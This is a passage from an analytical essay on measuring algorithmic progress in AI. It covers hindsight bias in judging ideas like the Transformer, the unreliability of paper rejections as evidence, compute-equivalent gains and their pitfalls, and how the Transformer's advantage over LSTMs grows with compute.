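Fischhoff's students could not ignore what they knew about an outcome when he asked them to, so a scorer should rely on documents written before the outcome was known. To list the candidate ideas, the scorer can fix some dates in advance, such as the end of every second year, and take every idea that the main survey articles of that time describe as important. A list made from memory will favor the ideas that won. A retrospective written later is also a poor substitute, since researchers have found hindsight bias in written accounts too, including Wikipedia articles.

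In a 2015 survey of deep learning in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that they expected recurrent networks to understand documents much better once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. Leading researchers therefore already thought attention was promising two years before the Transformer, and a scorer who calls it an unforeseen idea of 2017 is wrong. But LeCun, Bengio and Hinton did not forecast that attention would replace recurrent networks, so the scorer can record that as the novel part.

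The next step is to collect dated reactions to each candidate. Among the most useful is how quickly rivals switched to the new idea, because switching takes time and money. OpenAI released its first GPT model only a year after Google's researchers published the Transformer, which suggests that specialists elsewhere soon saw a substantial benefit. A slow switch is harder to interpret, because laboratories may have been waiting for better software or cheaper hardware.

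Forecasts can show whether an advance surprised people who had an incentive to be right. In 2021, a group of professional forecasters predicted that by the middle of 2022 the best model would solve about 13 percent of MATH, a set of competition math problems. Google's Minerva solved about 50 percent. The progress was surprising, but that does not establish that a deep insight caused it. Minerva combined a very large network with a lot of mathematical text and better ways of generating answers.

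The last step is to have people rate the ideas without knowing which succeeded. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel (2007) discusses a similar approach for patent cases, in which jurors decide on obviousness separately from the rest of the case. For AI, a scorer could describe a problem as it stood on a certain date, along with several proposed solutions, and ask raters how much each would help and how soon others would have thought of it. The raters need enough technical knowledge to follow the question. Mandel found possible signs that people with technical training are less prone to hindsight bias, but the effect was small at best.

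Anyone who can judge the Transformer already knows how it turned out. For less famous ideas, engineers from neighbouring fields may be able to judge without that knowledge. For famous ones, the scorer may have to correct the ratings of people who know the outcome. Suppose an expert now says that in 2016 there was a 60 percent chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1, of somebody building a successful language model on attention alone within two years. Fischhoff's students roughly doubled their odds on learning an outcome, so halving the expert's odds gives 0.75 to 1, or about 43 percent. In Mandel's baseball case, the odds of calling the invention obvious rose by a factor of 4.75, and dividing by 4.75 instead gives 24 percent. The two corrections are based on different measures and tasks, so they give only a rough range. The failed replications are a reason to report the uncorrected figure as well.

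### Rejected papers

Stories about reviewers rejecting famous papers seem to show that the ideas were not obvious at the time. In 2013 the first International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected the original paper on word2vec, a fast method for representing words as lists of numbers. Tomas Mikolov, its lead author, pointed out ten years later that the conference had accepted around 70 percent of submissions. In 2014 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, rejected the paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean on distillation, a now widely used method for training a small network to imitate a large one. The researchers said a reviewer thought the paper unlikely to have much impact.

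A rejection is nevertheless weak evidence, because reviewers reject most papers and often disagree. In the same year, the NeurIPS organisers had two committees independently review 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Suppose one paper in ten has a deep insight, and the conference rejects 60 percent of those papers and 75 percent of the rest. A rejection then lowers the chance that a paper has a deep insight from 10 percent to about 8. A rejection is also weak evidence of how novel the idea seemed, as reviewers may reject a paper because it lacks comparisons or is badly written.

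The text of the reviews is more useful than the decision to accept or reject. A reviewer who calls the method a minor variation on earlier work, and names that work, has given the scorer a precursor with a known date to check. Distillation did have a precursor, in which Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained small models to imitate large ones in 2006. People mostly tell stories about rejected papers that later succeeded, so a scorer should look up the reviews for every candidate on the list, including the ones that came to nothing.

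### Forgetting the ideas that failed

Hindsight can also make an idea look bigger than it was. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who wrote that historians make an existing order seem inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and pushing the others into the background. When a successful idea's rivals are forgotten, its success looks like the result of exceptional merit, although luck may have played a part.

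The Transformer had close rivals. In May 2017, a month before it appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also dropped the recurrent network and processed words in parallel. It used convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring words, and it beat Google's best LSTM system while training faster. Scorers who have forgotten this will credit the Transformer with the whole move away from recurrence. If they remembered it, they would probably say that several groups had made that move and that the Transformer was the best version.

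Reporting only the best result also inflates measured gains. Suppose researchers try 20 changes to a network, none of which has any real effect, and each measurement is off by about 20 percent in either direction. The best of the 20 will, on average, appear to save compute by a factor of about 1.45. If the other 19 go unpublished, the winner looks like a real advance. Repeating the measurement in a new experiment corrects for this, because a lucky result will usually shrink.

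A scorer who lists only the successes also cannot estimate how often promising ideas work, and that rate affects how hard it is for a small team to collect deep insights. If one in ten ideas that look equally promising works, finding ten that work takes about a hundred attempts. A large research community can make them at the same time. A single team would need either a lot of compute for experiments or a much better way of picking ideas, and Yudkowsky's scenario depends on the second.

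### The surprise criterion

The 2023 reviewer asked which debater's view made later events more surprising, a test with a sound basis in probability theory. If an event had a probability of 60 percent under one view and 20 percent under the other, its occurrence should shift the odds by a factor of three in favour of the first. Scorers can use events that neither side mentioned, which is useful because Yudkowsky and Hanson made few precise forecasts.

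But after the fact, these probabilities come from people who know the outcome. Suppose supporters of each view double their odds in hindsight, as Fischhoff's students did. The 60 percent becomes 75 and the 20 percent becomes 33, so the factor of three shrinks to 2.25. Because the bias is stronger for unlikely outcomes, the factor probably shrinks further. This is what Fischhoff meant when he warned that people who underestimate past surprises test their beliefs weakly and find little reason to change them. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

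Zack M. Davis raised a similar objection in a discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), an essay about Yudkowsky's claims to foresight. He wrote that judging whose worldview made events less surprising is too subjective to count as a track record, since explaining why one's view fits the events is not much harder than defending the view itself. The discussion supported his point, because participants judged Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought Yudkowsky's claims looked closer to the truth than Hanson's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed on some points but thought the debate's central scenario, in which a small group takes over the world, looked even less plausible than it had in 2008.

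When a view allows for opposite outcomes, neither can count much against it, as one exchange in that thread shows. A commenter named habryka guessed in 2022 that teams of about ten people would continue to push AI forward. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence but added that the same view also predicted major contributions from huge teams.

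People can also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, when students believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. The AI debate may contain an example. Yudkowsky has said that he argued against Hanson in 2008 by pointing out that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design. The 2023 reviewer searched the book for words such as "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument.

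Hanson took a stricter position during the debate. He held that people cannot tell a theory that truly explains the past from one they have fitted to it afterwards, so they should rely on tools that have already made successful predictions, which for him mainly meant economics. The experiments support his premise, because people who try to set aside what they know mostly fail. His conclusion is more doubtful. Relying only on tested tools will always favour older theories, and a theory of something new, such as a machine that improves itself, has no track record yet. Economic theory may also predict ordinary technologies well but self-improving machines poorly.

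The criterion works best when the probabilities predate the event. Davis gave an example from the debate, in which Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use the hand-built database Cyc would come well before AIs able to learn from ordinary human writing. Language models have proved this wrong, and because Hanson's prediction was on record, nobody has to guess how much they would have surprised him. Where no such forecast exists, a scorer can have supporters of each view write down the probabilities that both views imply, and publish all the figures. If the two sides' figures for the same view differ by more than the gap between the views, the event cannot decide between the views.

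## Measuring one idea as a saving in compute

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it was hard to find a common currency for discoveries. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed one for AI in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much extra pre-training compute would have brought the same improvement as a given technique. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply afterwards, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or having it write out its reasoning. These techniques raised scores on different tests, so it was unclear whether ten more points on a maths test were worth more than ten on a reading test.

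The gain from an idea is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method needs 3 units to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 1, the gain is 3x, and the new method saves two thirds of the compute. A developer can also use the same amount of compute as before and get a better model. With a gain of 3x, the new method reaches with 100 units the performance that the old method would reach with 300, and researchers call the 300 effective compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho draws a gain as a curve of performance against compute shifting left without changing shape.

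Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls with the 0.1 power of compute. A method that makes this part 5 percent smaller at equal compute then has a gain of about 1.67x, because the old method needs that much more compute to match it. An experimenter who leaves the old method's removable loss 5 percent too high will also measure a gain of about 1.6x, even if the new method is no better.

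### From reference algorithm to ratio

To measure the saving, an experimenter chooses a reference algorithm, tunes it as carefully as the new method, fixes a performance threshold, trains both to that threshold, and calculates the ratio of the compute they used. The experimenter can distort the result at every step.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the Transformer's compute gain at 20x to 50x, using translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The 50x comes from a comparison with an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose outputs are combined. Ensembles use several times the compute of one network for a modest improvement, so they are easy to beat on efficiency.

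Their upper figure of 11x for mixture-of-experts has a different fault. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1, a conventional model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.8 million to train V3, a mixture-of-experts model that performed about as well. The two models also differed in their chips and in several other techniques, so the ratio includes the effects of those differences too. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prefer 7x, which comes from a more controlled comparison. Gundlach and colleagues settled on 2x or less. Ideally, the new method is compared with the best method in common use just before the idea appeared, and the two differ only in that idea.

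The most common fault is weak tuning of the reference method. Experimenters tend to spend more time choosing settings, such as the learning rate, for their own method than for its rival. Gundlach and colleagues could easily have made this mistake with their LSTM. They took most of its settings from a well-regarded 2017 study, which recommended dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training so that it does not memorise a small dataset. But their dataset was large, and a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and only 6.5 with it. According to the scaling law they fitted to their LSTMs, closing that gap takes roughly eight times the compute. If they had used dropout, they might have overstated the Transformer's saving in compute by a factor of about eight.

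A scorer should remove the dropout to measure what the Transformer itself contributed, but might keep it to measure what practitioners gained in 2017, because people trained LSTMs with it at the time.

Spending the same effort on tuning each architecture does not guarantee that each is tuned equally well. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes for every architecture. But researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings may still exist. A recent study found better settings for SGD (stochastic gradient descent), an older way of adjusting a network's parameters. Researchers had long thought SGD inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, the method that most of them adopted, but the new settings nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues still measured a gain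 of 1.67x for AdamW, a variant of Adam, over SGD, using settings that the study had recommended.

The next choice is the threshold, which Gundlach and colleagues set at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version in their component tests could reach. That loss is equivalent to guessing among about 200 equally likely word fragments, so they were comparing very weak models. At a stricter threshold of 4.4, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 29x instead of 7.9x, because its advantage grows with compute.

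Test scores can be even more sensitive than loss. Google made Minerva by training an existing language model, PaLM, further on carefully cleaned scientific text, and it did much better on the MATH problems than forecasters expected. On those problems, a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a PaLM with 540 billion, so the gain is more than 67x. On two easier sets of questions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 5x. When they extrapolated a simple trend for MATH, they got 1,700x, or 1.2 million x if Minerva answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. They considered some of these figures implausible. As they point out, a huge gain may only mean that extra compute barely improves the score, so almost any improvement looks like an enormous saving in compute.

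Both methods need to be trained on the same data, with a sensible balance between model size and amount of text, since a badly balanced reference wastes compute. They also need to train for long enough. Sanderson and colleagues trained each model for 50,000 steps, although the full-size model they used needs about 600,000 to finish training. An idea that mainly speeds up early training will look better in such a short test than in a complete run.

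The experimenter can calculate the ratio from single training runs or from curves fitted to many, and must also decide which compute to count. Davidson and colleagues report a gain of about 10x for Orca, a small model trained on explanations written by larger ones. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger models, even though the technique doesn't work without them.

### What the component tests found

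Gundlach and colleagues tested components by putting older parts back into a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trying at least three learning rates for each part. The table compares their results with those of Sanderson and colleagues, who used both published results and their own runs on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Gundlach and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
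|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of older networks | About 6x over an LSTM, at small scale | 20x to 50x (published results) |
| Mixture-of-experts | Up to 2x (published results) | 7x to 11x (published results) |
| Normalization before each operation instead of after it | 1.87x | – |
| AdamW in place of SGD | 1.67x | – |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44x | 1.87x and 1.35x (own runs), 1.7x (published results) |
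| Adding layer normalization | – | 1.84x and 1.42x (own runs), 1.67x (published results) |
| SwiGLU | 1.17x | – |
| RMSNorm in place of layer normalization | 1.09x | – |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05x | – |

None of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested individually on their small Transformer reached 2x. Measurements of the same idea can also differ. For rotary encoding, the table has values from 1.35x to 1.87x, while a 2021 test by the research group EleutherAI found only 1.1x to 1.3x. Text length may explain part of the difference, because Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on it and used passages of only 128 word fragments. A scorer with a threshold of 1.5x could cite a measurement for either including or excluding rotary encoding, but every measurement is below 3x. The method can separate a 10x idea from a 1.4x idea, but is less reliable at separating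 1.4x from 1.8x.

### Why gains fail to multiply

If ideas worked independently, their gains would multiply. In the Retro Transformer tests described earlier, the four small changes made after 2017 would then have given a combined gain of 3.55x, but they gave 1.33x. With the switch from the LSTM included, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all of the error in the larger one comes from the four small changes.

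One reason the gains from separate ideas may not multiply is that two ideas may solve the same problem. Suppose an old method needs 10 units of compute because its training is unstable. Better normalization or a gentler learning-rate schedule alone reduces this to 5, and both together reduce it to 4. Each idea alone gives a 2x gain, so multiplying the gains would predict 4x, but the actual gain is 2.5x.

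Another reason, the one behind the Model T comparison, is that developers choose components to suit one another. When Gundlach and colleagues tested this, putting back only the old placement of normalization multiplied the compute needed by 1.87, while putting back all the old parts multiplied it by only 1.33.

But some of the discrepancy may come from the measurements. The individual gains came from runs at a single model size, while the combined gains came from curves fitted across many sizes. Single runs give a combined gain of 2.7x. Compared with that figure, the prediction is only about a third too high, and using one old part no longer hurts more than using all of them.

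Sanderson and colleagues added ideas to an older design instead of removing them from a newer one, and their combined gain came closer to the product of the separate gains. They combined layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on GPUs. On their smaller model, the separate gains multiply to 3.65x and the measured gain was 3.48x. On the larger one, the figures were 1.92x and 1.80x. FlashAttention contributed almost nothing to these gains, so this is effectively a test of two ideas. The evidence shows that multiplying separate gains tends to overstate the total, but not by how much.

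Overlap also makes the credit depend on the order in which people adopt the ideas. In the normalization example, whichever idea comes first cuts compute from 10 units to 5, a 2x gain, and the second cuts it from 5 to 4, a 1.25x gain. These gains multiply to the correct total of 2.5x. A scorer with a threshold of 1.5x would count both ideas if each were tested alone, but only the first if they were measured in sequence. Historical order is the natural choice when the question is what each idea added at the time.

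Multiplying separately measured gains exaggerates the total most when the list of small ideas is long. Ten ideas that each save 1.5x when tested alone would multiply to about 58x, but if each adds only 1.2x on top of the others, the real total is about 6x. Anyone who supports Hanson's view with a long list of tested tricks therefore needs to measure the tricks together. A list of two or three famous ideas has the same problem, but with fewer overlaps.

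### The dispute over multi-query attention

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether AI could keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips. They divided ideas into those that help at any scale and those that mainly help with a lot of compute. The first group's combined gain of up to 3.5x is evidence that such ideas exist. The evidence for the second group is weaker, and much of the dispute concerns multi-query attention.

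Attention normally uses several "heads", each with its own record of the earlier words. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which the heads share one record. This saves a lot of memory when a trained model produces text. In Shazeer's tests, the part of a translation model that produces the output ran about 12 times faster, while training speed and translation quality hardly changed.

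When Sanderson and colleagues trained models with multi-query attention, they measured a gain of 0.67x at the smaller size and 0.93x at the larger. A value below 1x means the new method needs more compute than the old one. They interpreted the rise towards 1x as a sign that the idea depends on compute. Josephson (2025) summarised the study in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and used multi-query attention as a prime example of an idea that helps at large scale. He concluded that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

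But developers adopt multi-query attention to make models cheaper to run, and the experiment measured only training loss, which the idea makes worse and isn't meant to improve. The rise from 0.67x to 0.93x shows that this penalty shrinks in larger models, not that a benefit appears. The benefit was already clear in Shazeer's small translation model, and an engineer can predict how it grows by calculating how much memory the heads need. So this case does not show that researchers needed large experiments to find or confirm the idea.

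The reported gains also seem inconsistent with the reported losses. The larger multi-query model reached a loss of 3.535, slightly better than the reference model's 3.542. Under Sanderson and colleagues' rule, a method that matches the reference's final loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1x, so the reported gain of 0.93x cannot be right if the losses are correct.

### A developer's account

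AI companies can run far larger tests than academics, but they publish few of the results. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every leading company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", which are often about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x. With a 2x multiplier, a company can get the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He guessed that such improvements together came to about 4x a year.

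This fits Hanson's expectation of many narrow insights and a few wide ones, but it does not show which kind contributes more. Three 10x ideas give the same total gain as about 38 ideas of 1.2x, and Amodei did not say how many of each his company had found. He also did not name the ideas, the reference algorithms or the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check the figures. He measures in money, so a multiplier can come from using the chips better as well as from needing fewer operations.

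Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that Amodei is probably double counting. Byrnes works on AI safety and says he has no experience training language models. He reads Amodei's account as implying an improvement of at least 3,000x over seven years. Relying largely on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that better learning methods have produced an improvement of about 10x since 2018, excluding the Transformer and a correction to how developers balanced model size against data.

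In one of his examples, a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40 percent because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 percent, a real improvement of 1.5x. But if the company doubled its chips, it now performs only twice as many operations as before, while multiplying the 2x for chips by the 1.5x for engineering would give 3x.

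Published figures offer some support for this. A reply under the post listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025, with utilisation between 30 and 55 percent and no steady rise. This suggests that much of the engineering maintains efficiency as clusters grow rather than raising it.

Other replies weakened Byrnes's case. One pointed out that Amodei gave 4x as the current rate, not the rate for all seven years. Amodei had also cited his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year. Five years at 1.68x and two at 4x make about 214x, which is much less than 3,000x but still far more than Byrnes's 10x. Improved training data may account for part of the rest, although Byrnes doubts that Amodei was including it. Another reply listed many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimizer, which gains perhaps 2x. A member of their team answered that the study covered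 only the years up to early 2023. Byrnes had first estimated 3x to 5x and raised this to 10x after the discussion.

Byrnes shows how double counting could happen, but without access to Amodei's records he can't show that it did. A scorer can avoid the problem by counting the operations that chips actually perform as compute, and counting a method as an idea only if it needs fewer operations.

### What the yardstick misses

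That rule excludes a lot of useful work. FlashAttention reorders attention's operations so that less data moves between a GPU's fast and slow memory. It does not reduce the number of operations, so its formal gain is 1x, yet it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Measuring time instead of operations would capture this, but the result would also depend on the speed of the chips. Byrnes notes that such engineering has a limit, because a chip cannot do more than 100 percent of its rated work. A company at 40 percent utilisation can gain at most 2.5x this way.

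This measure also misses improvements in training stability, because experimenters usually compare only the runs that finished. If an old method fails halfway through every second run and its replacement never fails, the finished runs may show no difference. A developer using the old method would still use, on average, 50% more compute for each finished model.

Techniques for handling long texts are harder to value. The original Transformer needed too much memory to be practical on long passages. Multi-query attention and its successors reduced this problem, and YaRN lets a model trained mostly on short texts handle long ones with little extra training. Byrnes considers these techniques very important but has no number for them. Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected their benefit because they used passages of 128 word fragments, about a paragraph.

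The measured gain from instruction tuning can depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that learned from human examples and human ratings to do what users ask. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it gained more than 3,900x at following instructions, as rated by human judges, but nothing on many standard language tests. They call the first figure overly optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model on exactly that kind of judgement. A scorer could report 3,900x or 1x for the same idea, and neither figure describes it well.

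Some techniques save training compute by using more compute each time the model is run. In one case Davidson and colleagues examined, a model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model picks the best. This is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute to produce. The technique therefore suits a few important problems better than a service with millions of users.

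In other cases no ratio exists. A language model without web access cannot report this morning's news, however much compute its developer uses for pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition leaves the gain undefined when the old method can never reach the threshold. A scorer should list such ideas separately and describe what became possible, since leaving them out would favour ideas that only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities.

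### Converting an ability into compute

Researchers have measured the gain from reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, as an equivalent increase in compute, even though the models seem to have a new ability. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates this increase at about 10x and explains the method.

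They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their scores on a test. From the curve, they read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They then divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model from which OpenAI probably built o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the result was about 9x. Across other tests and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ran from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

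The conversion assumes that Ho and Berg matched the right models. OpenAI has not said which model it built o1 on, and Ho and Berg note that o3, a later reasoning model, may come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. They also ignored other improvements made over the same period, and thought that doing so could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

The estimate includes the effects of both the new training and longer thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when its extended thinking is on. Comparing it with and without extended thinking, Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. On a logarithmic scale, half of a 10x gain is roughly 3x. The training idea alone would then fall well below a 10x threshold, and the other 3x requires extra compute for every question.

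The amount of compute equivalent to a gain in score also depends on where the gain falls on the curve. Suppose that on some test ten times the compute raises an ordinary model's score from 50 to 75 percent. If the curve is S-shaped, going from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1.5 times the compute, while going from 90 to 95 percent takes about 4.8 times. Near the top, a few flawed questions can also change the result. For large gains, there may not be enough text for the equivalent pre-training run.

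The choice of test has a similar effect. With its longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition maths problems as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the tests that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and scores improved little on tests of fiction writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. They suggest that reasoning helps most when a computer can check the answer, which makes training easier, and most published tests are of that kind. A figure of 10x for "reasoning" is therefore closer to a figure for mathematics and science questions. Because that estimate exactly equals a threshold of 10x, a scorer using that threshold should report the range of 1x to 100x and say how the count changes if reasoning is excluded.

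## Ideas whose value grows with compute

Some ideas are worth more to a developer who has more compute. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM, for example, was 7.9x at one of the loss thresholds mentioned earlier and 29x at the other. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). An ordinary multiplier, such as 10x for reasoning, is the value of f at one chosen C.

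### Constant, rising and shrinking gains

The shape of f depends on the exponents in the two methods' scaling laws. If the exponents are equal, the new method needs the same fraction of the old one's compute at every scale, and the idea is scale-independent. AdamW seems to be scale-independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that as compute grew, Transformers improved at almost the same rate with AdamW as with SGD, so AdamW's 1.67x gain should hold roughly at any scale.

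If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. Suppose the old exponent is 0.05 and the new one is 0.1. Halving the removable loss then takes about a million times (2^20) more compute with the old method and 1,024 times more with the new one, so the gain grows by a factor of 1,024 without any further ideas. In general, f grows in proportion to C raised to the power 1 − (old exponent ÷ new exponent).

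An idea's gains can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites work finding that removing low-quality text from training data helped at modest compute, but that with enough compute it was better not to filter at all. Some older designs, including the LSTM, can beat the Transformer when compute is very small, so an experimenter who tested only at that scale might have discarded the Transformer.

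### Testing LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues turned to scale because their small-scale measurements explained much less progress than others had reported. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 22,000x between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about 76x at small scale, the product of 7.9x from the changes they had tested and roughly 2x from mixture-of-experts, 3x from better datasets and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into word fragments. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained. The 2024 paper had warned that its extrapolation ignored scale dependence, and that no pair of models in its data showed a gain of even 10,000x.

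To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text: modern Transformers, "Retro" Transformers with four later refinements undone, and LSTMs. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million, and every model was trained on 40 word fragments per parameter. The researchers then fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9 to the best results in each family.

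| Model family | Fitted exponent | Fall in removable loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19 percent |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 19 percent |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 14 percent |

The difference between 19 and 14 percent compounds as compute grows. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 means cutting the removable part from 3.4 to 2.5. With the fitted exponents, the LSTM needs about 98 times more compute to do this and the modern Transformer about 27 times more. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 3.6, from 7.9x to 29x. This advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

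Extending the fitted lines gives a gain of about 77x at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. At 2023 levels, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the gain is 352x. They used the early Transformer for the 2023 figure to exclude later refinements.

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four refinements' combined gain of 1.33x as constant rather than growing with compute. This is an approximation, because the difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the gain as compute grows a millionfold.

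### How far to trust the 352x

The experiments cover a narrow range of compute. The largest Transformer has about 18 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on 18 times as much text, so its training took roughly 330 times the compute. The largest runs used around 10^17 FLOPs. To reach 2023 levels of compute, the researchers had to extend the lines by another factor of about 100,000, and they had no LSTM of that size to check the result against.

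The statistical errors in the fitted exponents are at most 0.001, so Gundlach and colleagues tested what would happen if something else had distorted the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer. They made the gap 25 percent wider or narrower. If the curve still has to pass through the loss they measured at 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain by 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x, as mentioned earlier. If they change the exponent and leave the rest of the formula alone, it ranges from 17x to 2.16 million x. The narrower range is fairer, because the second method also changes the predicted loss where they had already measured it. Changing the assumed floor to anything between 1.6 and 2.2 mattered much less.

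The LSTM is the most likely source of error. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a single layer, but that does not seem to explain the gap, because a two-layer version did worse at every size they tried. Its other settings are easier to question. They searched for good learning rates only up to a certain network width, then extrapolated the rates for the four widest LSTMs. If those rates were slightly wrong, the largest LSTMs would perform worse than they should, and the fitted exponent would be too low. The LSTMs also updated their parameters using 32 word fragments at a time, a setting from the 2017 study, while each Transformer used 128.

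With the fitted exponents, the early Transformer's gain grows about 32-fold between 10^16 FLOPs and the compute of 2023, reaching 352x. If better settings closed half the gap between the exponents, the gain would grow only about 6-fold, to something like 60x.

Two other estimates are lower. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. This is close to the 77x for 2017, although the older system was three years out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 6.6x at 10^22 FLOPs. Its statistical model assumes that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so it could not have detected a difference in exponents. Its data also mix models from many teams, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same text. Their conclusion that the gain rises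 with compute is therefore better supported than any particular value at large scale.

The published totals have also changed between versions of the study. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gives 6,930x by 2023, about twice the 3,360x in the revised text. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, summarized the first version using 2025 compute instead of 2023 compute, and Forethought's figures also come from an earlier version. A scorer should take all the numbers from one version and say which.

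### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second large gain in the study comes from correcting how developers split compute between model size and training text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at similar rates, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. With 100 times more compute, a developer would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times more text under Kaplan's recommendation, and a model 8 times larger on about 12 times more text under DeepMind's.

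Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that DeepMind's equation for the loss is right, worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's recipe, and asked how much compute the better recipe would need to match it. Their formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain from the corrected recipe |
|---|---|
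| 10^18 | 1.1x |
| 10^19 | 1.0x |
| 10^20 | 1.2x |
| 10^21 | 1.8x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7x |
| 10^24 | 18x |

Kaplan's recipe for balancing model size and training data agrees with the 2022 correction at around 10^19 FLOPs, so the correction brings no gain there. At 2023 levels of compute, Kaplan's recipe gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the corrected one gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. If Kaplan's team had got the balance right, there would be no gain to count in 2022.

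The formula overstates how much compute developers saved at the largest scales, because they did not follow Kaplan's recipe that far. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. At that compute, a model built to Kaplan's recipe would have had more than 2 trillion parameters, and the formula gives a gain of over 20x. Putting PaLM's actual parameter and token counts into the same loss equation gives a little under 4x. *Algorithmic progress in language models* separately found a gain of 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2 and 4x for models the size of PaLM.

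### One old idea that looks like many new ones

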